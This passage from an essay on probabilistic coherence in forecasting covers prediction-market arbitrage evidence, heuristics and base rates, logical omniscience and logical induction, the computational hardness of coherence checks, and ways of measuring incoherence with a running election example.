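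Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm isn't evidence that it's harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to study, or may have found none and been unable to publish. The experiments on learning also support both sides. People stopped reversing their preferences after someone took their money, but they lost money first. A forecaster can't learn this way if their questions resolve in 2060 and no trader exploits their incoherence.

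### Arbitrage on prediction markets

A reviewer suggested to Arkes and colleagues that many financial analysts make a living from incoherence. The researchers replied that prices can be irrational without being incoherent, as when stock returns vary with the weather. Prediction markets avoid this difficulty because traders buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, and anyone can check the prices against the rules of probability.

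*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest estimate of the profits from inconsistent prices, $39.6 million on the exchange Polymarket in markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from "yes" and "no" tickets on the same question, $29 million from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, and only about $95,000 from logical relations between separate markets. The most successful account made $2 million.

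Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter criteria and found only $291,424 for the same period. Their total for events listed up to the end of 2025 was $1.12 million. They counted trades only if the trader completed a set of tickets within ten minutes, or bought tickets and used the exchange's conversion tool on them within about ten seconds. They also left out trades in the "yes" and "no" tickets of a single question, because Polymarket treats these as two views of the same list of orders.

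Saguillo and colleagues had grouped each trader's purchases over roughly an hour, which is long enough for news to arrive. Someone who buys "yes" at 40 cents and "no" at 50 cents half an hour later is sure of a 10-cent profit, but the market's prices may have been consistent at every moment. The stricter figure is therefore better evidence about incoherence, though it probably misses some real cases.

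Two other studies looked at the prices on offer instead of completed trades. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) examined 173 basketball games and found only seven usable inconsistencies within a single market, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. A trader staking at most $100 on each could have made $210 in total.

Inconsistencies between related markets were more common. A team can't win by several points without winning, yet on 290 occasions a trader could profit because a bet on the bigger win was priced too high relative to a bet on the win. The median return was about 1%. In 77% of these cases, the trader could buy an average of only about 15 tickets.

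Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, searched far more widely, across 1.9 million logical relations among more than 255,000 Polymarket contracts. In a simulation using past orders, an ideal trader who took every opportunity earned 3.5% a week after fees. Nobody earned this return, and other traders might have reacted to such a large competitor.

Inconsistent prices do cost somebody money, and some traders specialise in finding them. The sums are small for an exchange that handled over $3.7 billion during the 2024 US elections. Gebele and colleagues also found that the median profit from a conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026, which fits the sceptics' claim about learning.

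It is less clear whether incoherent people bear these losses. One trader may set the price for A and another the price for B, so the prices can be incoherent even if every trader is coherent.

Inconsistencies last longer when they are harder to exploit. Shi and colleagues found this for contracts whose logical relations are hard to discover. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, found that equivalent claims keep different prices across ten platforms, partly because traders who exploit the gap must tie up their money until the event resolves. Most forecasts are under even less pressure to be consistent, because nobody trades on them.

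### Useful strategies and large worlds

The second claim, that good strategies can produce incoherence, has its clearest support in studies of choice. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. This breaks a rule that adding an option shouldn't reverse a choice between the others, yet there is nothing wrong with the guest's behaviour, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

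Forecasts can also seem incoherent when questions only look related. "A wins" might mean winning the vote in one question and taking office in another. A tester must rule out such differences before judging the forecasts incoherent, but they can't excuse a forecaster who gives 40%, 35% and 60% for the same election using the same definitions.

Simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, provide a better argument against coherence in forecasting. Someone using the take-the-best heuristic to compare two investments looks first at the most reliable indicator and, if it favours one of them, ignores the rest. Such rules can produce circular rankings. But a study of 51 environments found that in 90% to 97% of comparisons, conditions held under which such a rule makes the same predictions as a weighted sum of all the indicators. When there is little data, the rule can predict better than the weighted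 sum because it has less to estimate and so makes fewer errors from chance patterns.

Suppose the election forecaster uses the best single indicator for each question: A's polls, B's polls, and how often third candidates have won similar elections. Each answer might be more accurate than a complicated model's, even though the three are incoherent together. That is a good reason to start with the heuristic, but the forecaster can then adjust the answers to 35%, 30% and 65% with a few seconds of arithmetic, which improves the total Brier score whoever wins.

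Ecological rationality also suggests a different view of base-rate neglect. Dunwoody describes experiments in which people made 200 predictions with feedback and then 100 without it. The base rate and a specific cue were equally useful in the long run, but one of the two kept changing. People followed the base rate 37% of the time when it had been unstable and 56% when it had been stable. When an unstable base rate gave a 10% higher success rate, they followed it 69% of the time.

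These people seem to have learned sensibly how far to trust each source. Someone who has seen base rates shift has reason to rely on them less, so doing so doesn't necessarily break Bayes' rule. The experimenter finds a violation only by supplying the prior and assuming that everyone accepts it. A pure coherence test avoids this assumption by asking forecasters for their own prior, estimates of the evidence and conclusion.

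Gigerenzer objects more broadly that the rules of probability belong to what Leonard Savage called small worlds, such as lotteries, where someone can list every possible state and consequence. In a large world, where unforeseen things happen, he thinks nobody can construct a meaningful probability distribution, even a subjective one. Bayes' rule can then mislead, as it would a turkey that used it to grow more confident of its safety each morning it was fed, and so was most confident just before being killed for Thanksgiving.

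The turkey is another coherent forecaster who is badly wrong. But checking the election forecasts doesn't require a list of everything that might happen, because "neither wins" covers a third candidate, a cancelled election and possibilities nobody has imagined. Gigerenzer's argument may be a reason to refuse to give probabilities in a large world, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has already given three conflicting ones.

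One objection is that coherence is impossible to compute. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 3,000 beliefs about 150 acquaintances, who would have to compare about 4.5 million pairs. (At one second per pair, this would take 156 eight-hour days, not the six years they state.) This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants all their beliefs to be coherent, but much less of one for someone answering three questions about one election.

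### What people mean by "probable"

Another challenge is that some famous examples of incoherence may not be incoherent. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda in a way that suggested she was a feminist and not a bank teller. Most people then said it was more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This breaks the conjunction rule, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

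Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that whether people answer the Linda problem incorrectly depends on what they take "probable" to mean. In ordinary speech it can mean plausible, or supported by evidence. Suppose 2% of women are bank tellers and 0.2% are feminist bank tellers, but among women who fit Linda's description the figures are 0.5% and 0.4%. The description makes "feminist bank teller" twice as likely as before and "bank teller" only a quarter as likely. It therefore supports "feminist bank teller" and counts against "bank teller", even though "feminist bank teller" is still less probable. Someone who took the question to be about which statement the description supports would be right to choose "feminist bank teller".

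If that is what people were doing, the experiment didn't show a violation of coherence. As evidence, Gigerenzer notes that the error largely disappears when people are asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. But this doesn't settle what the original participants meant. The new wording may remove the ambiguity in "probable", or it may make it easier to see that one group is part of the other, in which case the original participants did make a mistake.

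Bets are better evidence than verbal rankings because they pay out when a statement is true, however plausible it sounded. The two betting studies that Arkes and colleagues mention found violations of the conjunction rule, so misunderstanding the word "probable" can't explain every case. But the possibility of misunderstanding is still a good reason not to infer incoherence from verbal rankings. The ambiguity matters much less when forecasters give numerical probabilities and know they will receive a Brier score.

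### Coherence as a means to an end

The sceptics accept that coherence can be useful. They note that a male cichlid fish that sees one rival beat a second, and the second beat a third, can infer that the first is stronger than the third. But they think this inference is valuable only because it helps the fish avoid fights it would lose.

The other example Arkes and colleagues give is a study by Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, in which 27 legal professionals and 127 law students judged realistic rape cases with DNA evidence. When the evidence was given as conditional probabilities, 45% of the professionals and 55% of the students found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% and 33% when it was given as counts of people. The two forms are logically equivalent, so Arkes and colleagues recommend that courts use the same one consistently, to treat defendants equally.

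This seems to conflict with their claim that inconsistency has rarely been shown to do harm. The cases were exercises, but in a real court, which of two equivalent descriptions is used could determine whether someone goes to prison.

Even if consistency has no value in itself, forecasts usually serve a goal, and people using inconsistent forecasts need to know which number to use. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 40% chance of winning and B a 35% chance, but puts the chance that either A or B wins at 60%. A company should build a factory only if that last chance is above 70%. A manager who adds the two separate forecasts will build it, while one who uses the 60% won't.

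## What can be asked of reasoners with limited time and logic

The election forecaster can easily satisfy the axiom that certainties have probability 1. But if "certain" covers every truth of logic and mathematics, a coherent person must give 100% to every theorem, however long its proof, and 0% to every statement that can be disproved. Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience, and no person or machine has it.

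According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

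### A distant digit of pi

Suppose a tester asks a forecaster for the probability that the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is 0, that it is 1, and so on up to 9, and the forecaster gives 10% to each. The ten probabilities add up to 100%, as they should. But the definition of pi already determines the digit, so the forecaster has given only 10% to a mathematical truth and 10% to each of nine contradictions.

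Unlike the election, which has three possible outcomes, this question has only one, so the only coherent forecast is 100% for the right digit and 0% for the rest. That forecast would get a total Brier score of 0, while the forecaster, who spreads the probability evenly, gets 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90. Someone who picks a digit at random and gives it 100% has a one in ten chance of being perfectly coherent. They score 0 when right and 2 when wrong, so over many such digits they would average about 1.8, twice as bad as the forecaster's 0.90.

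It would be odd to call the forecaster who gives each numeral the same probability unskilled. No known method could compute a digit of pi that far out, and each numeral makes up about a tenth of the digits computed so far. An opponent would also have to know the digit to be certain of taking money from this forecaster, whereas anyone who knows that only one candidate can win can be certain of taking money from the election forecaster.

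In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. You may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you may know the program and the input but not have had time to work out the result. Thinking harder helps only in the second case. Many forecasting questions involve both kinds. A forecaster may not know how forty districts will vote, and may also not have worked out what their district forecasts imply about who will win a majority.

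The statistician I. J. Good tried to keep the axioms by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but reveals only part of what they know. The forecaster can then be coherently uncertain about the accomplice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this uncertainty is no longer about the digit.

The philosopher Ian Hacking answered Savage in 1967 by weakening the axioms so that what they require of a person depends on what that person knows. A person must add the probabilities of two events if they know that the events can't both happen, and must give a theorem 100% once they know it is a theorem. The pi forecaster passes because they know that only one of the ten digits can be right but don't know which. The election forecaster who gives 40%, 35% and 60% fails because they know that A and B can't both win.

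Hacking's version seems too lenient in two ways. It lets a forecaster give 91% to the digit 7 and 1% to each of the others, although nothing favours 7. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing a rule until someone has proved the relevant implication leaves open what probabilities to give before then. Hacking's version also excuses anyone who never considers how their forecasts are related.

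### How hard coherence is to check

A set of n yes-or-no questions has up to 2^n combinations of answers. Ten questions have at most 1,024, which a computer can list instantly. Fifty have up to about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take 13 days to list at a billion per second. At the same rate, listing the combinations for a hundred questions could take about 40 trillion years.

Some methods can check coherence without listing every outcome, but no known method is fast in every case. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete, as Pitowsky's result about pairs of events also suggests. It is hard because if someone gives 100% to every statement in a logic puzzle, their forecasts are coherent exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test of coherence would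 also be a fast test of whether a puzzle can be solved.

Coherence is easier to demonstrate than incoherence. If 100 forecasts are coherent, some probability distribution over at most 101 of the possible outcomes reproduces them, and anyone who has that distribution can check it quickly. If they are incoherent, some set of bets, called a Dutch book, makes the forecaster lose in every outcome, but confirming this may require another enormous search. An incoherent forecaster may therefore be safe in practice, because opponents can't find the bets either.

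Even when a reasoner starts with coherent beliefs, calculating what they imply can be hard. A Bayesian network describes a probability distribution compactly by giving each event's probability under every combination of its direct causes. With 100 events and at most three causes each, 800 numbers are enough to describe a distribution over 2^100 outcomes. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating the exact probability of an event from such a network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even guaranteeing a rough approximation is NP-hard.

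The complexity results concern the worst cases. An election with 100 candidates and one winner has only 101 possible outcomes, including "none of them", and checking the candidates' probabilities only requires adding them up. The difficulty depends more on how the relations between questions overlap than on how many questions there are. The results may therefore be a reason to excuse someone who contradicts themselves across 100 closely interrelated questions about trade, war and oil prices.

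### Asking people to be less incoherent

If people can't be fully coherent, we could treat coherence as an ideal and ask them to get as close as they can. The philosopher Lyle Zynda defended this view in 1996, and Julia Staffel later developed it in detail. Defending it requires a reason to think that being less incoherent benefits a person who will never be fully coherent.

One reason comes from betting, where Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measure incoherence by how much an opponent can be sure of winning, relative to the size of the bets. If the election forecaster raises "A or B wins" from 60% to 70% and changes nothing else, the guaranteed loss on the three tickets falls from 15 cents to 5.

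The other reason is accuracy. The nearest coherent forecast to 40%, 35% and 60% is 35%, 30% and 65%, which improves the total Brier score by 0.0075 whoever wins. Going only halfway, to 37.5%, 32.5% and 62.5%, improves it by 0.0056, or three quarters of the full gain. Staffel and Glauber De Bona studied when this works in general. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, gives two of the results, which hold for a range of scores and measures of distance:

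- Moving any part of the way in a straight line towards the nearest coherent forecast improves the score in every outcome.
- If one forecast scores better than another in every outcome, it is also less incoherent.

Both results have short explanations for the Brier score. The score is convex, which means that a mixture of two forecasts never scores worse than the same mixture of their scores. So if the nearest coherent forecast beats the original in every outcome, any forecast between the two does too. The other result holds because the Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the outcome that occurs. A forecast that is closer than another to every corner of the triangle of coherent forecasts is also closer to every point on the triangle, so it is less incoherent.

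The guarantee holds only for moves in the right direction, which depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score, the nearest coherent forecast must be the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. If distance is instead the sum of absolute changes, then 40%, 35% and 75% is one of the nearest coherent forecasts, since it changes the numbers by 15 points in total and no coherent forecast changes them by less. But raising only "A or B" makes the Brier score worse if neither candidate wins, even if the forecaster stops short of 75%. The logarithmic score requires a third measure of distance.

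Finding the nearest coherent forecast for a large set of questions is at least as hard as checking whether the set is coherent, but a forecaster can get some of the benefit without finding it. Suppose the three election forecasts are part of a list of 100, and the forecaster notices only that A and B cannot both happen. Changing those three forecasts to 35%, 30% and 65% still improves the total score by 0.0075 in every outcome, even if the other 97 forecasts contradict one another. Any correction that makes the smallest squared change needed to satisfy one real logical relation also improves the total score in every outcome, so a forecaster can fix problems one at a time as they notice them.

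Measuring degrees of incoherence doesn't solve the problem of pi, though. An opponent who knew the digit could buy that ticket from the forecaster for 10 cents and collect $1, a sure profit of 90 cents on a $1 ticket. An opponent can guarantee a profit of at most 5 cents per dollar staked against the election forecaster. By this measure, the sensible pi forecaster is 18 times as incoherent as the election forecaster, who made an obvious mistake. So we also need to decide which logical relations should count.

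### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but limit the opponent. They imagine a reasoner who publishes a price every day for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy and sell at these prices. A slow process of deduction produces more and more theorems over time. By day n, it might have produced every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

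The opponents are computer programs that choose each day's trades within a time limit, which can grow no faster than some polynomial in the day number. At any time, each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far gives a possible value for a program's shares. A program exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner that no such program can exploit satisfies the logical induction criterion.

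For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a program buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the program has risked at most $5 and makes 50 cents every day after that, so it exploits the reasoner. A program can also profit from statements that are never settled. If "X or Y" is a theorem but neither X nor Y can be proved, a program that buys ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents pays $5 for shares worth at least $10.

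This is much less strict than the rule against Dutch books. A reasoner violates the criterion only by making a pattern of mistakes that some reasonably fast program could profit from forever. A single sure loss of 15 cents is allowed, and so are a million of them.

The criterion also gives the intuitive answer about pi. Suppose each day's statement is that a particular digit of pi is a 7, and the digit is always too remote to compute in time. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a program that bought every share would pay 8 cents for something worth 10 cents on average, and its profits would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 12 cents, a program could profit by selling. So unless some fast method predicts the digits better, the price must approach 10 cents.

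The reasoner also learns how statements are related before it can tell which are true. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of groups of seven statements in which exactly three are always true, but it's hard to tell which. The reasoner's seven probabilities eventually add up to about 3, and continue to do so as the individual probabilities change. If the total repeatedly rose noticeably above 3, a program could profit each time by selling one share of each statement and waiting for the proofs. For the same reason, the reasoner's ten probabilities for the value of a remote digit of pi eventually add up to about 1.

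They prove that such a reasoner can exist by describing an algorithm:

1. List every program that could trade against the reasoner, by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and stopping it when its time runs out.
2. Give each program a budget, and scale down its trades so that it can't lose more than this in any case that the published theorems leave open.
3. Combine the programs into one large trader. Program number k joins on day k, and its version with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), which keeps the trader's possible losses finite.
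4. On day n, search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The large trader can never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 in total. This means no single program can make unlimited gains, because the large trader always holds a fixed share of that program's trades and would then make unlimited gains too.

The search for prices always succeeds because the programs have to change their trades gradually as prices change. A program that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between. Without this requirement, the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents" would have no workable price, because at any price below 50 cents it is true and everyone should buy, and at 50 cents or above it is false and everyone should sell. With the requirement, the prices of such statements settle extremely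 close to 50 cents.

Under these guarantees, the reasoner's probabilities become fully coherent only in the limit, and on any particular day they can be badly wrong. We can't calculate how long to wait, because a way to do so would also let us determine whether any given statement is a theorem, and logicians have proved that no program can do this for every statement of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

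A tester can't apply the criterion directly either, because changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a reasoner satisfies it. But the idea of matching the opponent to the reasoner still applies. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that the polynomial time limit isn't crucial to the definition. Using slower opponents would produce a less capable reasoner that needs less computing power. A tester could likewise ask whether someone with the forecaster's time and tools could have found the contradiction.

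### When coherence costs accuracy

Thorstad argues that people with limited time often have to choose between more accurate methods and more coherent ones. The argument is about methods rather than the beliefs they produce, so it doesn't conflict with the results about moving towards the nearest coherent forecast.

One example is judging which of two cities is larger. The take-the-best heuristic stops at the most reliable clue that favours either city. It never produces a circular ranking, but a single unusual clue can mislead it. A more cautious version keeps checking clues until one city is ahead by two. This should often be more accurate, but it can produce circular rankings.

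| Clue, most reliable first | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

City B leads A after the second clue, but A wins the next three, so the cautious method ranks A as larger than B. It ranks B as larger than C after four clues. But C beats A on the first two clues, so the method stops there and ranks C as larger than A.

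Complex methods can produce incoherent judgements because a method that decides how much information to use can use different information for each comparison. Using a greater variety of methods can have a similar effect. Thorstad imagines someone who buys cereal for an aunt every week. They could apply the same crude rule each time, or think carefully once, rely on memory for a while, and then think carefully again. The careful shopper eventually notices that the aunt's favourite brand has become smaller and more expensive. This week's judgement about what she would prefer then contradicts last week's, although the cereals have not changed since last week.

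None of these examples involves probabilities, and the argument only partly applies to probabilities. Suppose the polls support 40% for A, 35% for B and 75% for "A or B", and a forecaster estimates each number by whichever method suits it best. If the errors are independent and typically about 5 points, the expected total Brier score is 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075 worse than the best possible, and the forecasts for A and B typically add up to about 9 points more or less than the forecast for "A or B". Someone who knows nothing and gives 33%, 33% and 67% is coherent, but their expected score is 0.0117 worse than the best possible. So using several methods makes the forecasts more accurate and less coherent, as Thorstad predicts.

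But the forecaster can then spread the error across the three probabilities by adjusting them to the nearest coherent set, which reduces the expected penalty from 0.0075 to 0.005. The three city comparisons can't be repaired this way. At least one of them must be wrong, but reversing a correct one would add another mistake.

The tradeoff returns when contradictions take a long time to find, because checking 100 interrelated forecasts against one another for an hour leaves less time to read the news. Thorstad objects to giving coherence complete priority over everything else, but not to paying attention to it after choosing a method.

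### Judgements from small samples

People may also become incoherent because of how they estimate probabilities. Suppose someone estimates A's chances by recalling or imagining ten similar elections and counting how many A wins, then does the same with ten new elections for B and ten more for "A or B". If the true chances are 40%, 35% and 75%, the residual will average zero, but its typical size will be about 26 points. With 100 elections for each question, it will be about 8 points. A single residual of 15 points is unremarkable for someone who relies on small samples. If they counted all three events in the same ten elections, their answers would automatically be coherent.

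In 2014, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed a model in which memory errors also produce a systematic bias. People estimate an event's probability by counting the remembered cases in which it occurred, but they misread each case with probability d. If the event occurred in a proportion p of the cases, they correctly count it in p(1 − d) of them and wrongly count it in another (1 − p)d. Their average estimate is therefore (1 − 2d)p + d, which is closer to 50% than p is.

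For an event and its complement, the average estimates still add up to 1, because the errors cancel. But if someone divides the possibilities into four, the four estimates add up to (1 − 2d) + 4d = 1 + 2d on average, or 1.2 when d = 0.1. A tester who asked only about complements would find this person coherent on average and miss the excess.

With the same error rate, true chances of 40%, 35% and 75% become average estimates of 42%, 38% and 70%, which miss additivity by 10 points. The model's average residual on this kind of question always equals the error rate, d. An error rate of 15% would therefore reproduce the running example exactly if the coherent memories were 35.7%, 28.6% and 64.3%, which are close to the coherent correction of 35%, 30% and 65%.

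This fit isn't evidence for the model, because some value of d will match any residual of this kind up to 50 points. The model also predicts that the forecaster would give a 15% chance to "A and B both win", which nobody who understood the election would say. Misreading memories may explain why people are incoherent about the weather or their own habits, but it doesn't fully explain incoherence when they can see that something is impossible.

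Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a different explanation in 2020, the Bayesian sampler, in which people read their samples correctly but allow for how small the samples are. Someone who imagines eight elections and sees A win all of them shouldn't conclude that A is certain to win. A simple adjustment is to add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, which gives an estimate of 9/10. The average estimate is then 0.8p + 0.1, the same as in Costello and Watts's model with d = 0.1, so the four-way split again adds up to 1.2.

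In Costello and Watts's model, thinking for longer doesn't reduce the bias, because people misread the same proportion of cases however many they count. In the Bayesian sampler, the bias shrinks as the sample grows. With 98 imagined elections instead of eight, the probabilities in the four-way split add up to 1.02.

The Bayesian sampler's probability estimates also show a tradeoff between accuracy and coherence. With eight sampled elections per question and true chances of 40%, 35% and 75%, raw counts are coherent on average but have an expected total squared error of 0.082. The adjusted estimates have an average residual of 10 percentage points, but their expected total squared error is only 0.056.

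Even here, someone who sees how the questions are related can do better by adjusting A and B towards one third and "A or B" towards two thirds. Their estimates are then coherent on average, and the expected error falls slightly further, to 0.053. Adjusting all three towards one half led to incoherence because it treated the questions as unrelated.

### Which relations a fair test can use

A fair test should therefore use only relations that the forecaster could have seen in the time given. Hacking's proposal instead uses what the forecaster actually knew, which would let a forecaster pass by never comparing any two answers. A tester can check whether a relation was visible by asking the forecaster afterwards whether A and B could both have won, or by testing whether similar people spot the connection in the same time.

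By this standard, assigning 10% to each possible value of a remote digit of pi passes, but assigning 12% to each fails, because anyone can see that the ten probabilities should add up to 100%. Which errors count as visible also depends on the forecaster's time and tools. An answer of 10% for the 87,653rd digit is good for someone with a pencil and five minutes, but poor for someone with a computer and an hour if the question is worth that effort.

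How the tester presents the questions also matters. A forecaster can compare three election questions on one page in a few seconds. If the same three are scattered through a list of 100, the forecaster would have to search 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At a minute each, the pairs alone would take more than 80 hours. A contradiction in such a list may show that the forecaster organised their work poorly, but it is weaker evidence that they can't reason about elections.

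If the questions are weeks apart, the answers may differ because the forecaster changed their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar criticism of experiments on circular preferences, which often combine choices made at different times. To rule this out, a tester can ask all the questions together, or show forecasters their earlier answers and let them revise.

A tester with fast software can find contradictions that no unaided person would notice in an afternoon. Penalizing a person for these would be unfair, though it is fairer to penalize a forecasting system that could have run the same software before answering.

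## Measuring incoherence and separating it from noise

Some forecasters fail a coherence check by 15 points and others by 1. To treat them differently, a tester has to choose a measure of incoherence, and different measures can rank the same forecasters in different orders. The tester also has to work out whether a failed check reflects a contradiction, since rounding, unclear questions and random variation can also cause failures.

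### Residuals, distances and sure profits

The raw residual is the easiest measure to calculate. A forecaster who gives 40% to A, 35% to B and 60% to "A or B wins" has a residual of 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.60 = 0.15. The residual works well for comparing many answers to the same kind of question, and its sign shows whether the separate events get too much probability or too little. But a tester who wants the average size of the residuals has to drop the signs, because residuals of +0.15 on one election and −0.15 on the next average to zero. Collins and colleagues criticise some early studies for letting coherence errors cancel in this way while scoring accuracy with squared errors, which can't cancel.

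Residuals from different equations aren't comparable. If an equation links three forecasts, a residual of 0.15 means that at least one is off by 5 percentage points or more, whereas if it links fifteen, each might be off by only 1 point.

The straight-line distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set avoids this problem. If the forecasts are p₁, …, pₙ and the nearest coherent set is y₁, …, yₙ, the distance is √((p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²). For forecasts of 40%, 35% and 60%, the nearest coherent set is 35%, 30% and 65%, so the distance is √(3 × 0.05²) = 0.087. Using the coherent set instead would have improved the forecaster's total Brier score by the square of this distance, 0.0075, whoever won.

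*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes similar measures for other proper scores. Replacing a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set under one of these measures improves the matching score by at least the measured distance, whatever the outcomes. So if the forecasts will eventually be scored, it makes sense to use the measure that matches the score.

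They also describe a version for forecasts based on counts of past cases. Suppose the 40% and the 35% each come from 100 past elections, but the 60% comes from only 10 others. The coherent probabilities that make these counts most likely are about 38.6%, 33.6% and 72.2%, so the forecast based on the fewest elections changes the most.

Another approach is to ask how much money an opponent could be sure of winning. Filbry and colleagues point out that without a limit on stakes this gives only a yes-or-no test, because an opponent who can win 15 cents for certain can win $15 million by making the same bets larger. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide the sure loss by the amount put up for the bets. Andrews and Sarkar divide by the total stake, counting $1 for each $1 ticket bought or sold, and calculate the result with a linear program:

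*Choose stakes b₁, …, bₙ, with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1, to make the smallest value of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all outcomes j as large as possible.*

Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A positive stake is a bet on the event, and a negative stake is a bet against it. In the election, the best stakes are a third of a dollar against A, a third against B and a third on "A or B". The opponent makes 5 cents whoever wins, so the measure is 0.05.

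Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to find the coherent set of probabilities whose largest difference from any one forecast is as small as possible. That set is again 35%, 30% and 65%, and the largest difference is 5 points.

The profit can't be larger than this difference. If the coherent set were correct, the opponent's expected profit on each bet would be at most the stake times the difference between the two probabilities. The total expected profit would then be at most 5 cents on $1 of stakes, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one. Proving that the opponent can always reach this limit requires the minimax theorem. Because the two values match, anyone can check the answer by hand. The bets prove that the incoherence is at least 0.05, and the coherent set proves that it is at most 0.05.

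All three measures of the election forecasts are sure profits under different limits on the stakes. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) limits each bet separately. With a limit of $1 per ticket, the opponent makes 15 cents, which is also the smallest total change that would make the forecasts coherent. If the squares of the stakes can add up to at most 1, the opponent stakes about 58 cents on each ticket and makes 8.7 cents, the straight-line distance.

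The choice of limit can affect which forecaster looks more incoherent. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) compares a bookmaker who gives 50% to each of three candidates with one who gives them 60%, 70% and 20%, where exactly one candidate must win. Both sets add up to 150%, and an opponent can guarantee a profit of about 17 cents per dollar of total stake against either bookmaker. But per dollar that the opponent puts at risk, the guaranteed profit is about 33 cents against the first bookmaker and 43 cents against the second, which the opponent gets by betting only against the first two candidates.

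Profit per dollar of total stake suits a large set of questions with complicated logical relations, because the program uses all the relations at once. But it reflects only the most profitable contradiction. If the forecaster gives the same 40%, 35% and 60% for a second, unrelated election, the profit is still 5 cents per dollar. The straight-line distance rises from 0.087 to 0.122, so it better reflects that the forecaster has made the same mistake twice.

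### Contradictions near 0% and 100%

Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its complement, and another gives 89% and 1%. The sums are 110% and 90%, each 10 points from 100%, so the three measures above treat them alike. But the first forecaster's 60% implies a 40% chance of the event, which is fairly close to 50%. The second forecaster's 1% implies odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the event, while the 89% implies about 8 to 1.

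In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use a measure that distinguishes these cases. They treat the forecasts as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader whose prices move as people trade with it. Someone who moves the price of an event from p to q earns ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit that someone can guarantee by trading with the market maker. It needs no separate limit on stakes, because each trade makes the next one less profitable.

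For an event and its complement with forecasts x and y, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

This profit is about 0.010 for the pair 0.50 and 0.60, and about 0.057 for the pair 0.89 and 0.01. The opponent gets the larger profit by moving the 0.89 up to 0.966 and the 0.01 up to 0.034. The table compares the measures, including a statistical one explained below.

| Measure | 0.40, 0.35 and 0.60 (election) | 0.50 and 0.60 (complements) | 0.89 and 0.01 (complements) |
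|---|---|---|---|
| Raw residual (size) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.087 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Sure profit per dollar staked | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sure profit against the market maker | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Frequentist measure | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

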